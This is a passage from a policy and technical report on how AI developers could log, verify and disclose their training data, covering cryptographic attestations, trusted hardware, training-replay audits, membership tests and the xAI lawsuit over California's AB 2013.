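| Decision | Use version 1.3 with a threshold of 0.8 |
| Alternatives | Trained small test models at 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.7 the answers were worse, and at 0.9 too few pages were left |
| Consequences | Removes 60% of pages and most forum posts. We haven't checked which dialects it removes |
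| Scope | English web pages only |
| Approved by | Head of data |
| Challenges | Website owners can write to the data team |

The admission about dialects may be the most useful line in this record. An employee could write the whole record in ten minutes, but the main difficulty is getting busy people to keep doing it. *Lore* notes that records in separate files often go out of date, and proposes storing the reason for a code change in the same entry that saves the change. A training pipeline could also block any new filter setting that has no record attached.

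AI can help write decision records, but the reasons it records may not be the real ones. *GADR* (2026) describes a system that drafts these records from meeting transcripts. In a test on five meetings, it captured most of the decisions experts had found. When the researchers let it draw on other material for more depth, it risked adding things nobody had said. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), software architects reported that they let AI write the records but insisted on human judgment for the reasons.

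Datasheets often give too little detail about filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to follow the templates in form but describe filtering only in general terms. The safety filtering section of the newer *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise lists categories such as personal data and sexual content, but not how much the developer removed.

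Some effects of a filter become known only when someone studies the result. The word list applied to C4 removed 42% of the documents labeled as African American English, and the people who applied it couldn't have recorded that in advance. A datasheet is a natural place to report such a finding.

| Question about the filter | Code and settings | Decision record | Datasheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this threshold? | No answer | Yes | From memory |
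| What else did staff try? | No answer | Yes | From memory |
| What writing scores highly? | Outsiders can test it | Only what staff had noticed | Yes, if somebody studied it |
| Whose text did it remove? | Outsiders can estimate it | Only what staff had noticed | Yes, if somebody kept the rejects or counted them |

The decision record is the best addition to a log because it contains the answers to two questions, which nobody can reconstruct later. It is also a written disclosure, so the third premise does not hold for a log that contains only what the pipeline recorded automatically.

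### A logged reason is still a self-report

Skeptics can object that a decision record is no more trustworthy than any other statement by the developer, since dating a reason doesn't make it true. WeatherDesk's employee could write "too much spam" when the real reason was that the forum's owner had threatened to sue.

The date does make it harder for WeatherDesk to change its stated reason later. The employee who records the reason in March doesn't know what a journalist or a court will ask two years later. If the company then claimed that it had dropped the forum to protect users' privacy, the old record would contradict it, provided the company couldn't have altered or deleted the record. A datasheet written after the complaint wouldn't provide this check.

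This advantage shrinks if employees expect outsiders to read the records. They may write "to improve quality" every time, which is as hard to disprove as the statement that training data "may include" copyrighted works. Requiring each record to list the alternatives considered would help, because readers can check that part against the log. For example, WeatherDesk's record mentions test models at thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9, and if the log contains no such training runs, someone made those models up.

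## Whether outsiders can trust a pipeline log

Because WeatherDesk runs its own training pipeline, the log is still the company's account of itself, only more detailed than a written disclosure.

Anyone who receives the log needs to know who issued it, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether it was complete and accurate when the pipeline wrote it. A digital signature shows who issued the log, but WeatherDesk could edit the log a year later and sign the new version. Recipients can detect such an edit only if somebody outside the company holds a dated copy of the original log or its hash.

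Neither the signature nor the outside copy would reveal a dataset that the company had kept out of the log from the start.

### Signed records in software builds

Software companies already use signed attestations, which are machine-readable statements about how something was made. Under a framework called in-toto, a project's owner writes a plan that lists each step and who may carry it out. Whoever performs a step signs a record containing the hashes of its input and output files. The recipient's software checks the signatures against the plan and checks that the files leaving one step are the files entering the next. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) explains that this lets a recipient confirm that the expected parties did the work in the expected order.

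In WeatherDesk's pipeline, the hash of the pages leaving the quality filter would have to match the hash of the pages entering the program that removes duplicates. The hashes would differ if an employee added pages between the two, but they would still match if he added the pages before the first step.

Another framework, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), grades builds by how hard their records are to forge. At level 1, a record of the build exists. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key out of reach of the programmers' own scripts. The higher levels therefore take control of the record away from the people who write the software.

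An AI developer could do something similar by having the cloud company it rents computers from write and sign the log. This would help less with Google, which trains its Gemini models in its own data centers.

Developers can also sign a finished model, and the Open Source Security Foundation runs a project for this. The signature lets people who download the model confirm that it is the one the developer released. It covers the model's files and provides no information about the training data.

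The most useful tool for detecting later edits is a transparency log, a public register where people can add entries but nobody can remove them unnoticed. Sigstore runs one for software signatures. If WeatherDesk registered the hash of its pipeline log there in March and a different hash for the same training run a year later, anyone could see both.

### A Merkle tree with four documents

WeatherDesk could also register a hash of its whole manifest, but it would then have to show the entire list to prove that one document was on it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the documents' hashes in pairs.

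Suppose the manifest has only four documents: a guide to clouds (A), the blog post about the hailstorm (B), an encyclopedia article on fog (C) and a magazine article (D). WeatherDesk builds the tree in three steps:

1. It hashes each document, which gives four hashes: a, b, c and d.
2. It joins a and b and hashes the result to get ab, then does the same with c and d to get cd.
3. It joins ab and cd and hashes them to get a single value, called the root.

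WeatherDesk publishes only the root. When the blogger asks whether the company had her post, it sends her two hashes, a and cd. She hashes her own post to get b, combines it with a to get ab, and combines that with cd. If the result equals the published root, her post was on the manifest. She has seen no other document, and WeatherDesk can't produce hashes that would give the published root for a post it left out.

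The proof stays short for very large datasets. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) notes that the number of hashes in a proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents. For the 9.7 billion web documents that Olmo 3's developers kept, a proof would need 34 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

The method is less useful for showing that a document wasn't in the training data. An ordinary Merkle tree can't prove that a document is absent, although a developer who sorted the hashes could show the two adjacent hashes between which the missing one would fall. Even then, the blogger would need exactly the same text as WeatherDesk. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) warns that small differences in wording produce completely different hashes even if the meaning is the same. WeatherDesk's pipeline strips menus from web pages, so the hash of her copy might not match even if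 the company had trained on her post.

A developer can also put each document's source and license into the tree, as *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) does, so that nobody can quietly change a label after a complaint. A label that was wrong from the start would be just as permanent. The tree also doesn't show that WeatherDesk trained on the documents in the manifest and no others.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

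Some computer chips can supply part of this missing evidence. They have a trusted execution environment, a protected area where programs run without interference from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. A training run could use it like this:

1. The chip hashes the training program as it loads it into the protected area.
2. The program hashes the data it reads and the model it produces.
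3. The chip signs all the hashes with a secret key that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to extract.
4. An outsider checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's records and compares the program's hash with that of the published training code.

The signed record links one program, one dataset and one model. The outsider no longer has to trust WeatherDesk about that link, but does have to trust the chip manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia.

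*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small models, with up to about 15 million parameters, for tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the time. *Atlas* (Spoczynski and colleagues) applied the idea to a whole pipeline. Each step's record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a reader can trace a model back to its data. Fine-tuning a language model called BERT this way took less than 8% longer.

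Training large language models requires graphics chips (GPUs) and far more data than fits in protected memory. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems in *PAL\*M*. Their system hashes each record as the training program fetches it from ordinary storage. The program fetches records in random order, so the hash depends on which records it read and how many times, but not on their order. Training GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, from scratch took 5.6% longer than without the hashing. Fine-tuning models with up to 8 billion parameters took at most 2.3% longer.

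Preparing the data slowed down much more, by 38% in one test, because a program that cleans text spends so little time on each record that hashing takes up a large share of the total. This matters for a complete log because a pipeline reads the most documents during filtering. Chantasantitam and colleagues measured a hashing time of 2.4 milliseconds per record. At that rate, one processor core would take about 19 years to hash the 252.6 billion documents that Olmo 3's developers started with. A thousand cores could do it in a week, which a company that trains large models could easily afford.

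The percentages don't include the performance lost to the protected mode itself. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that this mode cut the output of two language models by 17.7% and 21.1%. Those models were answering prompts, and the effect on training may differ.

A bigger obstacle has been connecting many chips securely. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 leaves the direct links between GPUs unprotected, and large training runs depend on those links. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation that encrypts them. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) still calls training large models entirely inside trusted hardware "often impractical", but mainly refers to older systems that protect only the central processor.

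Better chips won't prove where data came from. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that a chip can't certify this, and they leave it to a trusted outside organization.

Physical access is another weakness. *Atlas* and *PAL\*M* both exclude physical attacks on the hardware from their security claims. The party under suspicion may own the building where the hardware runs, and may even have designed the chip, so an exclusion that may be reasonable for a customer worried about hackers is a problem here. Google, for example, trains Gemini on its own processors, so trusting a signature from one of them would require trusting Google.

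WeatherDesk could also train one model in the protected area on clean data and release a different one. Anyone who downloads the released model can hash it and detect the switch, but people who use a chatbot over the internet never receive the model. For them, the hardware would also have to sign the chatbot's answers. *PAL\*M* can do this, and it made simulated conversations about 4% to 11% slower.

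### Repeating parts of the training run

Outsiders can also test a log by redoing some of the work. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the "proof of training data", a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular model.

The developer gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints from training, which large developers save anyway. The one unusual requirement is that the developer must calculate the random seed from the hashes of all the documents. The seed sets the model's starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later swapped a single document in its records, the seed would change, and the checkpoints would no longer match the order of the data.

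The verifier recalculates the seed and then runs three kinds of check:

- **Memory.** A model is usually best at predicting text that it has just trained on. The verifier tests each checkpoint on 1% of the data that the developer says came right before it.
- **Jumps.** The verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and looks for unusual changes.
- **Retraining.** The verifier repeats suspicious stretches of the run and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

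Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and checked the memory effect on other models with up to a billion parameters. They caught a record that joined two separate training runs and another with fabricated checkpoints. They could also detect when the developer had left out as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used in a stretch of training.

Undisclosed extra data was harder to find. The memory check didn't detect it, because the verifier can't test a model on documents nobody has mentioned. When the researchers added 5% computer code to one stretch of ordinary text, the weights moved unusually far, and retraining confirmed that something was wrong. The new checks took about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting retraining.

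The method can't detect small additions, and Choi and colleagues write that it therefore can't yet catch copyright violations. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist in advance. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since defeated some schemes of this kind.

Newer methods rely more on exact repetition. The strongest example is OPEN-1B, a model whose training steps anyone can rerun on an ordinary computer. No single volunteer could repeat all 80,957 steps, so Donaghy and colleagues want many people to certify a few steps each. If they covered every step, and the published data and code reproduced every hash, that run could not have used a hidden dataset.

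Two other teams studied cases where a customer pays a company to fine-tune a model. Su and colleagues' method allows for the small numerical differences between types of chip, so the verifier doesn't need the same hardware as the company. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the checks added 14.3% to the computing. They caught every instance of the common kinds of cheating the team tried, including runs that changed a single token in an example.

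In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the company seals its records before it learns which steps the auditor will repeat. A prototype caught a false entry in the records for a model with 7 billion parameters. In tests on a smaller model, checking unusual-looking steps more often made audits 49% and 67% faster for two kinds of cheating, but 38% slower for skipped steps, which didn't look unusual.

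The table shows the size of the models that these methods have reached:

| Work | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues | 15 million parameters | None | Up to 0.32% more time |
| Choi and colleagues | 124 million | None | 1.3% of the training compute |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | 124 million | 8 billion | Up to 5.6% more training time |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | None | Five times the compute |
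| Su and colleagues | None | 4 billion | 14.3% more compute |
| Xia and colleagues | None | 7 billion | Depends on the number of steps checked |

OPEN-1B trained on 400 billion tokens, whereas Anthropic reported more than 10 trillion for Claude Opus 5. The fine-tuning results are also less relevant than their size suggests, because in those studies the customer chooses the data and wants to know whether the company used it. The public needs to check a developer that chose its own data and may not want to reveal all of it.

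### How much a spot check can find

Most of these methods check only part of a run. If a share *f* of the steps is false and an auditor picks *s* steps at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is roughly:

chance = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*

Spot checks can support a claim about the general makeup of the data, such as the 60% that WeatherDesk got from its magazine, much better than a claim that one book was absent. If the developer of a model like OPEN-1B had hidden data in 1% of the training steps, an auditor who repeated 300 random steps would have a 95% chance of finding some of it. But most steps contained about 4.7 million tokens, so a novel of 100,000 tokens would fit easily into one. An auditor who repeated 1,000 random steps would have only a 1.2% chance of picking that step.

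In principle, a company could avoid showing an auditor its data by using a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement about secret information without revealing it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving a single answer, because training is so long and each step depends on the one before. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a fairly small image model. At that speed, proving all of OPEN-1B's steps would take more than two years, and each of those steps involves far more computation than the image model's.

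Researchers have responded by proving narrower claims. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model's answers to an approved dataset without proving every training step. Liang and colleagues' method would let a company prove how well its finished model does on text that an auditor picks, without revealing the weights. It isn't designed to prove anything about the training data. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main calculations took 131 seconds.

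### What tests on a finished model can reveal

The hospital can scan its copy of WeatherDesk for libraries missing from the SBOM, but nobody can list a model's training documents by scanning the model.

The closest equivalent to a scan is a membership test. Someone has to choose the texts to test, and the test then estimates whether a model was trained on each one, usually by measuring how well the model predicts it.

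*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows how much these tests have improved. On a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the new test identified 66.3% of the texts the model had trained on while wrongly flagging 1% of those it hadn't. An earlier method identified 17.5% at the same false positive rate.

Even a 1% false positive rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose a writers' association tests 10,000 books, of which a company used 100. A test that detects 66% of the used books and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 66 books correctly and 99 incorrectly, so the company would not have used most of the flagged books.

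The figures probably also make the problem look too easy. The new test compares the fine-tuned model with the model it started from, but a developer that trains from scratch has no earlier model to compare with, and most documents make up a tiny part of its training data. In 2024, Duddu and colleagues considered membership tests too unreliable for audits.

Testing whole books or collections is more promising than testing short passages, because weak evidence from many passages can add up. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) does this for copyrighted books and scientific papers, with methods that limit the rate of false accusations. Those limits depend on having similar texts that were definitely not in the model's training data. If the suspected novels are from 2015 and the comparison novels are from 2026, the model may predict the older text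 more accurately for reasons other than having been trained on it.

A positive result can still give an investigator good reason to ask for more records, for example if a test strongly suggested that WeatherDesk's model had trained on a collection of novels that the log didn't list. This wouldn't prove that the log was false, because the model might have learned the passages from reviews or fan sites. A negative result would be very weak evidence that the model hadn't trained on a text, since a model can train on a text without memorizing it well enough for a test to detect.

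### Auditors, whistleblowers and penalties

Companies also write their own financial accounts, and investors rely on them partly because independent auditors check them. Auditors compare a sample of entries with records that the company doesn't control, such as bank statements, rather than recalculating every entry.

An auditor could check a pipeline log against records held by others. Publishers have copies of their contracts, and website owners have records of visits by the company's crawler. The auditor could also check how much computing the company used. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens took roughly a trillion trillion operations. If a cloud company's bills showed 50% more than that, the auditor could ask what the rest was for, though there may be an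 innocent answer, such as failed runs or experiments. This check would not detect a single novel missing from the log, because training on it would add far too little computing to show up on any bill.

The developer would probably choose and pay the auditor, as companies do for audits of their accounts, which gives the auditor a reason not to check thoroughly. President Biden's canceled plan for software would have avoided this conflict of interest by having a government agency check a sample of vendors' statements.

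Employees may be the best source on what a log leaves out. Someone has to switch off the logging or bring in unlogged data on a disk, and in a large company several colleagues would probably notice. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the act. A tip would also make technical checks far more effective. An auditor who repeats randomly chosen steps would probably never find the one that added an unrecorded novel, but could repeat it immediately if an engineer identified it.

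Penalties matter because no check catches everything. Su and colleagues' system requires the company doing the training to pay a deposit, which it loses if it fails a check. They calculate how large the deposit must be to make cheating unprofitable. In simplified form, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed the gain from cheating. If a false log would save a developer $10 million and the chance of detection were 1%, the penalty would have to be more than $1 billion. If whistleblowers and auditors raised the chance to 20%, just over $50 million would be enough.

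The AI Act already lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models that give it incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion. In the United States, falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

Laws like these are easier to apply to a log than to a statement that training data "may include" copyrighted books, because a log that omits a dataset contains a specific error. The developer could still say the omission was accidental, and pipelines do sometimes lose records. That excuse would be much less believable if the training program were set to reject any file without a log entry, because someone would have had to change the setting.

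## Who could see the log, and how it could support a written disclosure

The fifth premise is that developers can show the log to the people who need it. Those people want different things from it, and developers have some good reasons to keep parts of it private.

### What different readers want to know

Olmo 3's developers kept 9.7 billion web documents. At one log entry per second, a person would need about 300 years to read the entries for all of them. Few people would ever read a raw log, so most need somebody to extract an answer from it.

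Mara Lund, the fictional photographer who took the hailstorm picture, wants to know whether WeatherDesk trained on it. The answer may be a single line in the log, but she needs a way to search for it.

Business customers care more about their own risks. In a court brief on AB 2013, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and a coalition of scholars and civil society groups argue that companies in regulated industries could be liable if a model infringes copyright or breaks privacy law. They also describe a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes, which would predict weekend traffic badly. A customer could spot that problem more easily in a one-line description of the data than in millions of log entries.

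Researchers need much more detail. Some want to count the pages written in a dialect, and others want to check whether test questions leaked into the training data. Both groups need the documents themselves, or at least samples, because a log of addresses and hashes doesn't contain the text.

Regulators have the most use for the raw log, since they would have to check whether the developer's public statements are true. Parents, reporters and other members of the public would probably find a page or two of totals more useful.

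### xAI's case for secrecy

xAI (now called SpaceXAI), the developer of Grok, has argued in court that facts about its training data should stay secret. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before developers had to comply with AB 2013. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company made three constitutional claims and asked a federal court to block the law while the case continued.

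The company's main claim concerns trade secrets, which are facts that the owner has tried to keep secret and that are valuable because competitors don't know them. xAI says that its datasets' sources, their sizes and its cleaning methods all qualify. It argues that rivals who learned its sources would rush to acquire the ones they lacked. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and xAI argues that forced publication takes a secret by destroying its value.

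xAI also claims that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. It argues that consumers care about how well a model works and can't do much with facts about datasets, so the law mainly helps competitors.

Finally, xAI argues that the law is too vague to follow because it doesn't define "dataset" or make clear whether the required summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that xAI asked in its complaint whether a developer could give "the Internet" as its source.

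Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on generalities. The company never alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. In response to the claim that the law was vague, Bernal noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint with apparent ease.

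The free speech claim came closest to succeeding. Judge Bernal treated the disclosures as commercial speech because they help people decide which AI model to use. The government can regulate commercial speech more freely than political speech. Bernal doubted that the disclosures would be useless to every consumer, but left open whether California was demanding more than it needed. Bernal thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which wasn't enough to block the law.

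xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The state replied in July that the law requires facts that help consumers choose between models, and called this "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. The judges heard the case on November 18. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The court hadn't published a decision by November 28. The lower court has paused its proceedings, and developers still have to comply with the law.

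The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, but the judges' reasoning could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling on free speech could threaten the transparency rules in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The court could also allow some required disclosures and block others, as it did with California's climate rules, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Companies must report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but for now the state can't make them report indirect emissions or climate-related financial risks.

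A law that required developers to publish their logs would give xAI a much better trade secret claim than AB 2013 does. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that if California accepts the general disclosures that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted, xAI will struggle to show that compliance exposes anything valuable. A rival could learn far more from WeatherDesk's log, which lists the exact mix of sources, how many times the company repeated each one, and the threshold of every filter.

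On the other two claims, a log might help the state. A law that required "tokens trained on, by source" would be less vague than one requiring a "high-level summary". Numbers are also easier to defend as plain facts than explanations are. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology note that xAI objects specifically to two parts of the law, which require developers to explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned the data. A log couldn't supply those explanations anyway.

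### Privacy, security and enforcement

Privacy is another argument for secrecy, separate from concerns about competitors. A web address can include a person's name, or lead to a page that the person has tried to have removed. Hashes don't always hide the original data, either. If a log contained the hash of a phone number, somebody could hash all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and look for the match, which would take an ordinary graphics chip less than a minute.

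The list of pages that the filters removed may be the most dangerous part of a log. If a developer dropped documents because they could help someone make a biological weapon, the log would give their addresses to anyone who wanted to make one. An attacker who wanted to corrupt a model could also use the log to find small websites that the developer crawled every month, buy one whose registration had lapsed, and fill it with misleading text.

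But too much secrecy makes rules about training data impossible to enforce. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the California law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Without transparency, it adds, nobody outside a company can tell whether the company has removed that data. Secrecy also hinders rightsholders, who need some reason to suspect a company before they can sue it. A company that decides for itself what counts as a trade secret could use the label to hide a violation.

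Most of the objections are to publication, so these arguments conflict less than they seem to. xAI complains that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark information as confidential, but that objection doesn't apply to showing a log to an official who has to protect it. xAI also says its own staff can open only the data they need, and only for a limited time. It could give an auditor access on the same terms.

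### Four ways to give access

The options differ in how much they reveal, what they cost and how people could abuse them:

| Arrangement | Detail | Main cost | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the full log | Every entry | Checking it for private and dangerous material | Rivals copy the data mix, and attackers look for weak points |
| Offer a searchable index | An answer about one work at a time | Building the search and handling disputes | Rivals test a list of likely sources |
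| Give a regulator or auditor access | Every entry, for a few people | Skilled staff and secure systems | Leaks, or an auditor who doesn't look hard |
| Publish a summary computed from the log | Totals and shares | Little, once the log exists | Developers group sources so as to hide one |

Full publication already works for open models such as Olmo 3 and OPEN-1B, and it benefits researchers most. But both projects rely mainly on public datasets. A company that trains on private contracts and its users' conversations couldn't publish everything without breaking promises to other people.

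A searchable index would suit Lund best. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool shows where phrases from a model's answer appear word for word in the model's training data. The settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic came with a searchable list of about 480,000 books, so that authors could check whether they had a claim. That list covers books Anthropic downloaded, but an index built from a pipeline log could show which books a company had trained on.

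A "no" answer would need a warning that the search finds only exact copies. Competitors could also use the search to find sources to copy. A limit of 1,000 searches a day would stop them from testing 10 million websites, which would take 27 years, but in one day they could still test the few hundred sources most worth copying.

The best protection is to answer only people who own the work they ask about. The TRAIN Act, a US Senate bill from July 2025, takes roughly this approach. It would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's records if they believe in good faith that the developer trained on their work. A subpoena is slower than a search box but harder for a rival to misuse.

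Officials in other industries often get confidential access to company records. Medical device makers send their SBOMs to the FDA and don't have to publish them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology describes a drug pricing law that requires manufacturers to report to a state agency, which publishes the information unless it is a trade secret. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they selected it, and to give it to the AI Office on request.

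Courts have arranged such access too. In Tremblay v. OpenAI, a lawsuit by authors, a 2024 order set the terms on which the authors' side could inspect OpenAI's training data, using a secured computer with no internet connection. xAI cites the order to show that judges regard training data as secret, but it is at least as good an example of how to share secret data safely.

WeatherDesk could keep its own log and open it if an official asks. When training ends, it could deposit a hash of the log with the regulator, so that the agency could detect any later edit. The regulator wouldn't need to store the logs themselves. An agency that held the logs of every large developer would be an obvious target for hackers.

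Neither the EU nor California requires a summary computed from a log, although the table of sources in Olmo 3's report is close to one. Such a summary would be the cheapest arrangement to run and would reveal little about any single website. But the developer may choose the categories. WeatherDesk could combine the magazine with its web pages as "online and licensed text", and the program would correctly report 100% for that category. A regulator would have to define the categories in advance.

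Each of the other arrangements serves only some readers, so a sensible system would combine them. Everyone could read the computed summary, owners could ask about their own works, and officials could inspect the log. Full publication could remain voluntary.

### Unknown or withheld

Whatever developers publish will have gaps. CISA says that if an SBOM's author leaves a required field empty, they should state whether they don't know the information or are withholding it. They should also have a process for answering questions about security-related information they have removed. If the author withholds essential facts about a component, the recipient may treat the SBOM as incomplete.

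The rule would change the answers in a training data summary. These three fields are examples:

| Field | What developers often write now | What they would write under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Most-used websites | Kinds of website | "Withheld", if the company ran the crawler and has the addresses |
| License of a dataset that somebody else compiled | The data "may include" copyrighted works | "Unknown", if staff looked for a license and found none |
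| AI models that wrote synthetic data | Kinds of model | The names of models the company used itself, and "unknown" for AI-written pages in its web crawl |

When a disclosure says "may include", readers can't tell whether the developer is withholding the answer or doesn't know it. A developer that wrote "withheld" would be admitting that it had the answer, so a regulator would know what to ask for. A customer who read "unknown" would learn that there is a real risk the developer can't rule out.

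A developer could still write "unknown" to avoid an awkward answer. A log would make that riskier, because an auditor who found the model's name in an entry could prove that the company knew. The rule works less well when a company avoids finding out. CISA's two categories don't separate facts that nobody can establish from facts that nobody looked for, so a training data form should also ask what the staff did to find the answer.

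A developer could also mark every field "withheld". California's SB 53, which covers safety disclosures from the largest developers, partly addresses this problem. Sokhansanj explains that it lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. If AB 2013 had a similar clause, xAI could no longer complain that the law has no way to protect confidential information. The regulator would still need to list a few facts that no developer may withhold, such as whether it used pirated books.

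### A declaration with two parts

A log and a written disclosure could each supply what the other lacks. A program would calculate one part of the declaration from the log, and an employee would write the rest. WeatherDesk's might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the released weights and number of the training run | Computed |
| Amount of data | 150 million tokens in main training, 3 million in post-training | Computed |
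| Sources in main training | Magazine articles 60%, web pages 40% | Computed |
| Top websites | Encyclopedia (24 million tokens), national weather service (15 million) | Computed |
| Main filter | Quality classifier 1.3, threshold 0.8, removed 570,000 of 950,000 web pages | Computed |
| Log | Hash of the full log, deposited on the day training ended | Computed |
| Right to use the data | "Our contract with the publisher allows training. For web pages we rely on fair use." | Written |
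| Reason for the filter | "The previous version let through too much spam. We haven't checked which dialects this one removes." | Written |
| Gaps | "Publisher's name: withheld. Whether its freelancers agreed to AI training: unknown. We asked the publisher and got no answer." | Written |
| Completeness | "I asked the data team, and I know of no training data that bypassed the log." | Written |

The company would sign the whole document with its key, and the head of data would personally sign the written part. CISA asks only for the name of the organization behind an SBOM, but a named person is more useful here because somebody has to answer for the statements that no program can check. US law similarly makes chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify company accounts. A regulator should specify how senior the signer must be, or companies may pick a junior employee to take the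 blame.

The signer wouldn't have to vouch for the program's calculations. If a bug produced the wrong share for the magazine, the company would have to fix it, but the head of data wouldn't have lied. If the statement about completeness turned out to be false, investigators would know whom to question.

Putting the two parts side by side would also catch honest mistakes. In the earlier example, an employee working from the acquisition list could have described the magazine as a small licensed supplement. A reader who saw that description next to a computed share of 60% would notice the mistake.

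The computed part, however, includes the information xAI wants to protect. A form could replace exact shares with ranges, such as "more than half", and give the exact figures only to officials. But ranges as wide as those on the EU form would hide most of the detail the log added, so the regulator would have to choose them carefully.

The declaration could follow CISA's schedule for SBOMs, which calls for a new one with every version and a revised one whenever the author discovers new details or corrects an error. If Lund complained and WeatherDesk found her photograph in a model's training data, the head of data would revise the written part and leave the old version online. The computed part would stay the same, since the model had already trained on the photograph. If the company then trained a new model without the photograph, that model would get its own declaration.

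Some companies update their models so often that a full written disclosure each time would be a nuisance. A program could recalculate the computed part for every update, and the head of data would need to sign again only if the written part had changed.

### What this would cost

Small developers have the most reason to worry about costs. Popular AI notes that AB 2013 has no size threshold and also applies to people who substantially modify a model for public use. Two people who fine-tune a downloaded model and offer it to Californians may therefore have to cover the same twelve topics as OpenAI.

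In its motion, xAI complained that it would have to locate, catalog and summarize information about old datasets, and that this costs more the older the model is. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that developers already track such information and publish some of it with each model. The group adds that xAI, recently valued at $250 billion, has posted a disclosure and is still in business. This is a fair answer to xAI but doesn't help the two friends. If old records are expensive to reconstruct, as xAI says, that is a good reason to log the data as the pipeline uses it.

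The log itself would cost a small company little. At 150 bytes per entry, WeatherDesk's million web pages and 20,000 articles would need about 150 megabytes. Tools such as MLflow and DVC are free, although an engineer would have to set them up and make sure nothing bypassed them. A developer that fine-tunes somebody else's model would log only its own data and the hash of the weights it started from.

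Most of the remaining cost is labor. Checking the licenses of the 21 datasets behind the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would take 14 hours at the speed of the lawyers in Kim and colleagues' test. Outside audits and trusted hardware would cost far more, and regulators could reserve them for the largest developers. The EU already lets smaller companies list fewer websites.

Supporters of a logging rule should take seriously Vought's complaint that the old federal policy for software vendors imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Pipeline logs are unproven as a basis for public disclosure, and SBOM tools were often inaccurate even after years of government encouragement. A law that required every developer to adopt logs immediately could produce a lot of paperwork and little reliable information.

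But Vought mainly objected to a form in which vendors vouched for themselves, and that criticism applies at least as well to the disclosures that AI developers write now. Vought also left agencies free to require SBOMs, so he wasn't objecting to machine-readable inventories in general. A regulator could start with a trial at a few large developers. Each would file a computed summary along with its usual written one and record how many hours each summary took. The regulator could then see how often the two disagreed, and drop any field that nobody had used.
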